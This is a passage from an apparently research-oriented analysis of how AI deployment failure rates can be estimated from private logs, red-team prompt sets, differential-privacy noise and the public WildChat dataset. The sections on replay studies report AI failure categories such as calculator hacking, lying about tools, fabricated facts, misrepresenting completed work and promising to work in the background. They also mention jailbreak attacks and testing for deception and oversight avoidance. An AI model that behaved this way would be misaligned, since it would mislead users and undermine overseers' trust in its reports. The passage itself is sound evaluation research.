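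The logs also count conversations, whereas the deployment failure rate is per response. If jailbreak conversations contain twice as many user messages as others, and every message in them continues the jailbreak, their share of inputs is about twice their share of conversations. Clio can count messages without a language model, so the developer could publish the average number of messages per conversation for each category. Conversations on several subjects are harder to account for, because Clio puts each one in a single cluster. Anthropic estimates that these are about 10% of Claude.ai conversations.

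An outside tester could instead send its red-team prompts and results to the developer. The developer would train a classifier to distinguish the red-team prompts from those in its logs, calculate the weights and return one corrected failure rate. This would use the full text of users' prompts without showing it to anyone outside the company. The tester should also ask for the effective sample size and the average weight, which shows how much of the traffic the red-team set covers.

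Outside researchers would still find it difficult to choose the classifier's features, and that choice can change the result greatly. Anthropic found that its own researchers refined their questions over weeks, while outside partners couldn't do so on Claude data because every new dataset needed a privacy review. The partners practised on public conversations instead, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. An outsider who can run a weighting method only once would have the same problem.

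### Minimum group sizes

Minimum sizes protect people whose conversations would otherwise stand out, but they can remove the categories that matter most for a failure rate. Suppose the running example's traffic consists of one-message conversations and a developer analyses 250,000 of them. The sample would contain about 2,500 borderline requests, 25 direct harmful requests and 25 jailbreaks. If the minimum is 50, the developer publishes only the borderline count of these three. A tester who treats the missing categories as empty gets 5.0 failures per 100,000 instead of 8.2, which is 39% too low.

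When the categories are fixed, the tester can recover some of the missing information by subtraction. The published counts leave 50 conversations unaccounted for, and the minimum implies that neither suppressed category has more than 49. The corrected total would be about 5.5 failures per 100,000 if 49 were direct requests and about 10.9 if 49 were jailbreaks. Anthropic recognises that people can work out suppressed counts this way and doesn't consider it a privacy harm unless it reveals something about a person, a small group or an organisation.

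Open-ended clusters don't allow such a limit, because a model may describe similar jailbreaks in different ways. For example, 500 similar jailbreaks could be split into 20 clusters of 25, all below the minimum. Those 500 would make up 0.2% of the sample and, at the red team's failure rate, would add 60 failures per 100,000. Anthropic also merges some small clusters, which can combine activities with very different failure rates.

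A larger sample helps if the minimum stays the same. A sample of 500,000 would contain 50 jailbreaks on average and reach the minimum about half the time. But Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The testers couldn't identify any users. With a minimum of 500, the sample would need about five million conversations for the same chance of publishing the jailbreak count.

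A count of conversations about a sensitive subject such as self-harm may need to include more people than a count of conversations about cooking. Anthropic assesses its data releases against three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators. The data must not isolate one person's record, allow anyone to link it to other information about that person, or support a specific conclusion about an individual. Anthropic also uses a test from the UK's data regulator, based on whether a competent and motivated person could identify someone. Anthropic considers narrowing a group to 20 real people much more serious if they wanted advice on ending a relationship than if they liked swimming.

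A category may also be missing for reasons other than its size. Anthropic shared most of the pilot's findings about misuse but withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. A tester would need these descriptions to identify jailbreaks. In the three studies, reviewers redacted or removed clusters covering 2.96% to 4.28% of conversations. By comparison, the three groups that the red team covers in the running example make up only 1.02% of traffic.

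The developer may not have these gaps. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic turns off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check when it uses Clio for safety enforcement, and that a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. Even then, they say Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it groups patterns that recur across many conversations.

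### Adding noise to the counts

Differential privacy protects users by adding random noise to published results. It limits how much any one user's data can change the probability of any result:

P(result with the user's data) ≤ e^ε · P(result without it)

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the person's data were included could raise that estimate to at most 73% after seeing the results.

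Minimum sizes and instructions to omit private details don't give this guarantee. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from a local copy of Clio and argue in *CLIOPATRA* that such protections are insufficient. Anthropic considers an attack that plants conversations in its system possible but extremely difficult in practice. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees are hard to apply to Clio because it produces detailed text. Counts are much easier to protect than text of this kind.

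A common method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes large errors exponentially less likely. Its standard deviation is

√2 · Δ/ε

where Δ is the most that one user can change the counts. If the developer includes at most 20 prompts per user, Δ is 20. At ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 28 prompts, and 95% of the errors are within 60. For a group of 10,000 prompts, a typical error is therefore about 0.3%. For a group of 10, it is nearly three times the count itself, and the published number is negative about 30% of the time.

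The table shows how this affects the running example. Each error is the standard deviation of the noise in a group's contribution, in failures per 100,000 inputs, assuming the red team's failure rates are exact.

| Group | Contribution | Error with a log of 100,000 inputs | Error with a log of 100 million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline requests | 5.0 | 0.14 | 0.0001 |
| Direct harmful requests | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.0006 |
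| Engineered jailbreaks | 3.0 | 8.5 | 0.0085 |

The noise in the jailbreak count is larger than the estimate of 8.2 in the smaller log but hardly matters in the larger one. The noise stays the same size as the log grows, while the random sampling error of a count grows with the square root of the count. If the prompts are independent, the two are equal at a count of about 800 prompts, and above that the sampling error is larger. A developer with a very large log can therefore publish useful shares for rare categories under differential privacy, even though a minimum-size rule would hide them in a small research sample.

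Adding this noise to all three counts uses a total of ε = 1, because one user's 20 prompts can change the counts by at most 20 altogether. Publishing only the corrected total would reduce the noise by almost nothing. One user could still change that total by up to 20 prompts times the jailbreak failure rate of 30%, so the smaller log would again need noise of about 8.5 per 100,000. Publishing separate shares is more useful because other testers can combine them with their own failure rates.

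The limit on prompts per user can distort the shares. Anthropic describes attacks that send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Suppose a log of 10 million inputs contains 1,000 jailbreaks, and one person sent 500 of them. A limit of 20 reduces the count to 520 before any noise is added. Raising the limit to 500 keeps all the jailbreaks but raises the noise to about 707. It may be better to report the number of people who send jailbreaks separately from the number of attempts.

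Frequent updates also weaken privacy, because in the basic calculation the ε values of successive releases add up. To publish weekly counts for a year with a total ε of 1, the developer could use an ε of only 1/52 each week, which would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1,470 prompts to each count. This noise conflicts with the advice to use the most recent traffic, since a weekly count would have to include far more jailbreaks than an annual one to be equally accurate.

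Density ratios need protection too. If a developer returned exact results, an outsider could submit a red-team set, resubmit it with one extra prompt, and use the change in the results to learn whether users had sent anything similar.

Least-squares fitting of the density ratio (uLSIF) can be set up so that users' prompts affect the calculation only through the vector h, which contains the average of each kernel over traffic. The developer would centre the kernels on red-team prompts, since centring them on users' messages would expose those messages. It could then add noise to h and calculate the weights as before, with no further loss of privacy.

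However, the noise may be large. A kernel's value for one prompt lies between 0 and 1, so a user's 20 prompts could change the sums of 100 kernels by a combined total of as much as 2,000. At ε = 1, each sum needs noise with a standard deviation of about 2,830. If a log of 100 million inputs contains 10,000 jailbreaks, all very close to one kernel's centre, the noise is about 28% of their contribution to that kernel's sum. At the same rate, a log of one million inputs contains 100 jailbreaks, and the noise is about 28 times their contribution. Solving for the weights can magnify these errors when several kernels overlap.

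The developer can reduce the noise by rescaling the kernels so that each prompt's 100 values add up to at most 1. A user can then change the sums by at most 20 in total, and the noise in each sum falls back to about 28. This resembles stratification, which counts each prompt once, except that each prompt is divided among 100 overlapping groups. The calculation keeps some of the detail of density-ratio weighting, but it is reliable only for groups with many more than 28 prompts.

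## WildChat as a public substitute for private logs

Testers outside a company can avoid these privacy limits by using conversations that users agreed to make public. WildChat, which supplied the traffic shares for the stratified estimates, is one such collection. Zhao and colleagues gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Each conversation has a timestamp, an approximate location and a scrambled IP address, so researchers can link chats that probably came from the same person.

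Researchers already treat WildChat as a sample of ordinary use. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew 100,000 English conversations from it, after removing those labelled adversarial or explicit. A tester estimating how often a model produces harmful content has to keep such conversations, because jailbreaks and sexual requests are likely to cause many of the failures.

### Replaying WildChat with current models

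In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat can stand in for ChatGPT traffic. They randomly sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had current models write a new final reply to each, as in OpenAI's replay of its own logs. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure. They used the unweighted share of replies that failed as the predicted production rate.

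There were good reasons to expect poor predictions from WildChat. People who volunteer their chats for publication may avoid sensitive subjects, and the conversations were two to three years old. Most were also short, with at most two user messages in about 67% of them and only a single greeting in 3%.

Williams and colleagues report a similar test in their paper on replay. The blog post covers two more models than the paper, so its results differ.

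| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Error of WildChat predictions | 2.44x on average | 95% within a factor of 11 |
| Comparing models | Correct for 63.9% of pairs | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |
| Average error for misaligned behaviour, grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5x | 3.6x |
| The same, grader doesn't see it | 3.1x | 4.0x |

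In the paper, replaying recent ChatGPT conversations gave an average error of 1.75x, and using WildChat instead raised it by about 40%. Most categories had average errors below 3x. These averages are probably geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme errors. The published replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a geometric mean error of 1.75x but an ordinary mean of 2.6x.

The blog post gives the range of error for a single prediction as 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 11. If the rate predicted from WildChat is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, a factor of 11 in either direction allows a true rate from about 1 to 110. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65. WildChat therefore helps to separate common failures from rare ones, but it doesn't give a precise rate for any one of them.

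Reusing the previous model's production rate would probably have been more accurate. In the published figures, that forecast has a geometric mean error of about 1.8x for GPT-5.4. The error is also about 1.8x across all three releases for the nine harmful-content categories that the difficult prompts cover. But an outsider can make this forecast only if the developer publishes production rates, so WildChat is more useful for models whose developers publish none.

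Some of the error is due to chance. GPT-5.4's production rate for self-harm failures was 3.7 per 100,000 replies, so a sample of 100,000 replies would contain only about four, even if it perfectly represented ChatGPT traffic. The rate measured from that sample would be wrong by a factor of at least 1.6 about 45% of the time. Replaying all of WildChat would produce about ten times as many failures, which would reduce the chance error but would not remove errors caused by old or unrepresentative conversations.

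### Comparing models

A tester may care less about the exact failure rate than about which model fails less often. The paper reports 63.9% accuracy on pairs, a modest but statistically significant improvement (p = 0.0025) over the 50% expected from guessing. The blog post ranked the five models within each of 18 categories. A rank correlation of 1 means that WildChat and production gave the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

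WildChat prompts also exposed calculator hacking, the failure that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model did this at similar rates on WildChat prompts and in production, even though earlier models wrote the original WildChat replies. Old prompts can therefore expose a new failure if they give the model an opportunity to commit it.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.973.

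The comparison did not include other companies' production failure rates, so this agreement doesn't validate WildChat as a measure of them. Petri targets serious problems such as deception and attempts to avoid oversight. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary WildChat conversations may reveal a general tendency that also affects those problems. A more cautious explanation is that common faults, such as invented facts and poor decisions about refusals, determine much of both scores. Sheahan and Carroll also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with an older OpenAI model barely changed the ranking, but that check would not detect a bias shared by both judges.

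WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for others, because the earlier replies in each conversation came from OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues leave this question open and ask other developers to run the same comparison on their own traffic.

### When the grader can't see the reasoning

An outside tester usually can't read the model's full written reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used for the misalignment categories. Both publications therefore repeated the test without that reasoning. The graders still saw the final replies and, in the blog post's test, the tool calls.

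The average error rose slightly, and in the paper the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The error rose much more for some failures. In the blog post, it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, in which a model presents doubtful information as certain.

This difference follows from how OpenAI defines the categories. A model counts as fabricating a fact only if its reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. Without the reasoning, a grader can't reliably distinguish fabrication from an honest mistake. Weighting the prompts would not help, because the problem is in the failure labels.

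### Failures tied to tool use

Sheahan and Carroll marked six of their categories as most relevant to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. The six are calculator hacking, lying about tools, fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, misrepresenting completed work, and promising to work in the background. Prediction errors for these six categories were about 37 times larger than for the others.

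A few extreme errors probably account for most of that gap. The average error was 3.6x across the eight categories that concern misaligned behaviour, which include these six. The two numbers are compatible if 3.6x is a geometric mean and the comparison that gave 37 used ordinary averages. Errors in the six categories were also significantly larger on a second measure, which allows for chance variation in rare failures.

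The paper's explanation is that WildChat consists mainly of short chats and contains little agentic work. That is plausible, but the age of the data may not be the only cause. With recent ChatGPT conversations, the GPT-5.4 forecasts for these six categories had a geometric mean error of 2.2x, compared with 1.6x for the other 14 categories in that study. Calculator hacking accounts for the whole difference, and most of its error came from the replay conditions. Similar problems could have affected the WildChat predictions.

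Weighting can't correct for current uses that are missing from the old data. Suppose 5% of current conversations are long tasks with tools, and the model fails in 400 per 100,000 of them and 10 per 100,000 of the rest. The overall rate is then 29.5 per 100,000. If the public collection contains no long tasks, it gives an estimate of 10. Perfect weights would change this to 9.5, which is the correct contribution from the other 95% of traffic but omits the 20 failures from tool use. The tester needs new conversations that include long tasks with tools. Red-team sets have the same problem with ordinary use.

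The validation covered only ChatGPT, where agentic tasks are much less common than in Codex, so WildChat could be a worse substitute for Codex traffic than these results suggest.

### Who wrote the conversations

WildChat's users may be unusual compared with those in Microsoft's private logs. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared an expanded version of WildChat with conversations from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot. The Copilot data came from 2024 and included about 12,000 users, each followed for up to six months. A language model sorted both sets of conversations by subject, using the same instructions.

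The table shows the shares for users who were active on no more than ten days.

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

WildChat's mix of subjects was closer to that of Copilot's most active users than to that of less active ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical mixes, was 0.19 between WildChat and Copilot users active on at least 26 days, and 0.28 between WildChat and those active on ten days or fewer. Hicke and Tomlinson suggest that offering the chatbot through Hugging Face attracted unusually experienced users.

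The two sources also changed differently over time. Requests to gather information rose from 12.7% to 19.2% of Copilot tasks during the study, but in WildChat they fell from 22.7% to 11.3%. A tester who used the WildChat trend to update Copilot traffic shares would have lowered this share when it was rising.

Newer public conversations aren't necessarily more representative. The expanded WildChat runs to July 2025, but its later months contain large numbers of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation. These look more like software output than people chatting, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024.

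Copilot is also an imperfect guide to ChatGPT traffic because it is part of a search engine, and simple factual questions made up 62.4% of its tasks at the start of the study. ChatGPT's users may be closer to WildChat's than Copilot's are. The study shows that WildChat can be a poor sample of one company's users, but it did not measure failure rates, so it does not show how wrong a failure rate estimated from WildChat would be.

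### How far prompts move

Prompts can also vary greatly within WildChat. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared prompts from different periods, user groups and places. They used the first message of about 479,000 English conversations from a version of WildChat without toxic chats. They split the prompts chronologically into 12 equal parts, grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, and chose nine cities, states and regions with enough data.

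Their main measure, MAUVE, compares two samples of 1,000 prompts. It turns each prompt into an embedding, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and records the share of each sample in every cluster. If A and B are the two sets of shares, it forms mixtures

M_λ = λA + (1 − λ)B

for values of λ between 0 and 1. For each mixture, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of A and of B from M_λ. These divergences trace a curve as λ changes, and the area under the curve is the score. Samples with the same mix score near 1, and samples with almost nothing in common score near 0.

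Seegmiller and Preum then tested whether the shift affects what a model learns. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, one on prompts and replies from one part of WildChat and the other on data matching the test prompts' period, user group or place. GPT-4o compared the two versions' replies to 100 test prompts in each of 192 settings.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Model with mismatched data lost | Model with mismatched data won |
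|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The remaining comparisons were mostly ties. MAUVE scores fell as the time gap grew, even though all the prompts came from a single service over about a year. Later prompts tended to be longer and to give more detailed instructions. OpenAI's test used WildChat conversations that were at least two years older than the traffic they represented, so the mix of prompts had probably changed even more.

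A low MAUVE score doesn't imply an equally large change in performance. User groups were slightly more similar to each other than time periods were, but the mismatched model lost about twice as often in the user-group comparison. One likely reason is that the matched model in the time comparison trained on all the data up to the test period, including earlier months that the mismatched model could also use. This made the two models' training data much more similar than in the other comparisons.

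A few prolific users may partly explain the differences between places. Both published examples from Pennsylvania ask for a script about college sports, and two from Massachusetts use the phrase "vividly detailed" to request a story. Seegmiller and Preum suggest cultural and language differences as the explanation, but a handful of users could produce a low score if they wrote many of a region's prompts. Prolific users also make a failure rate from WildChat less precise, because hundreds of similar prompts from one person provide less information about other users than the same number from different people. A tester should therefore calculate the standard error by user where possible.

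These loss rates are not evidence about errors in a red-team correction, because the experiment changed the model's training data, while the correction keeps the model fixed and changes the mix of prompts. The experiment also measured how well small models follow instructions, not how often they produce harmful replies. The MAUVE scores are more relevant because they describe the prompts, and they show that a sample from one period or group may represent another poorly. OpenAI's smaller errors suggest that many failure rates can stay within a factor of three after a large change in prompts.

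### Weighting public conversations to published usage

A tester could try to correct WildChat's mix of subjects using published statistics on what people use chatbots for. This would be stratification by subject, applied to replayed WildChat conversations instead of the red-team set.

Among the less active users in both collections, creative writing accounts for 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot conversations. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model fails in 200 per 100,000 replies in creative-writing conversations and 10 per 100,000 elsewhere. Its overall failure rate would be 51.0 per 100,000 with WildChat's share and 16.7 with Copilot's. The difference in subjects alone would make an unweighted WildChat estimate about three times too high for Copilot.

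Weighting corrects this error but makes the estimate less precise. In a sample of 100,000 replies, about 43 failures would come from creative writing and 8 from everything else. The weighted estimate depends mostly on those eight, so its standard error is 22% of the estimate, up from 14% without weighting. It is still much closer to the true rate, as long as the published shares are right and each subject has the same failure rate in both sources.

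That second condition is uncertain. Copilot users may ask for help with a birthday poem where WildChat users ask for sexual fiction, and both would count as creative writing. Stratifying by type of user as well might help. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed their habits little and that most of the change in the overall mix came from new users with different habits. If similar people already appear in WildChat, a tester could give them more weight. But published statistics would have to include how much each type of user contributes to each subject, and scrambled IP addresses identify users only roughly.

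Searches of preprints, but not the wider web, found no study that weights public conversations to match published usage statistics and validates the resulting failure rates against production. OpenAI could do this by weighting its replayed WildChat conversations to match ChatGPT's current mix of subjects and measuring whether the 2.44x error falls.
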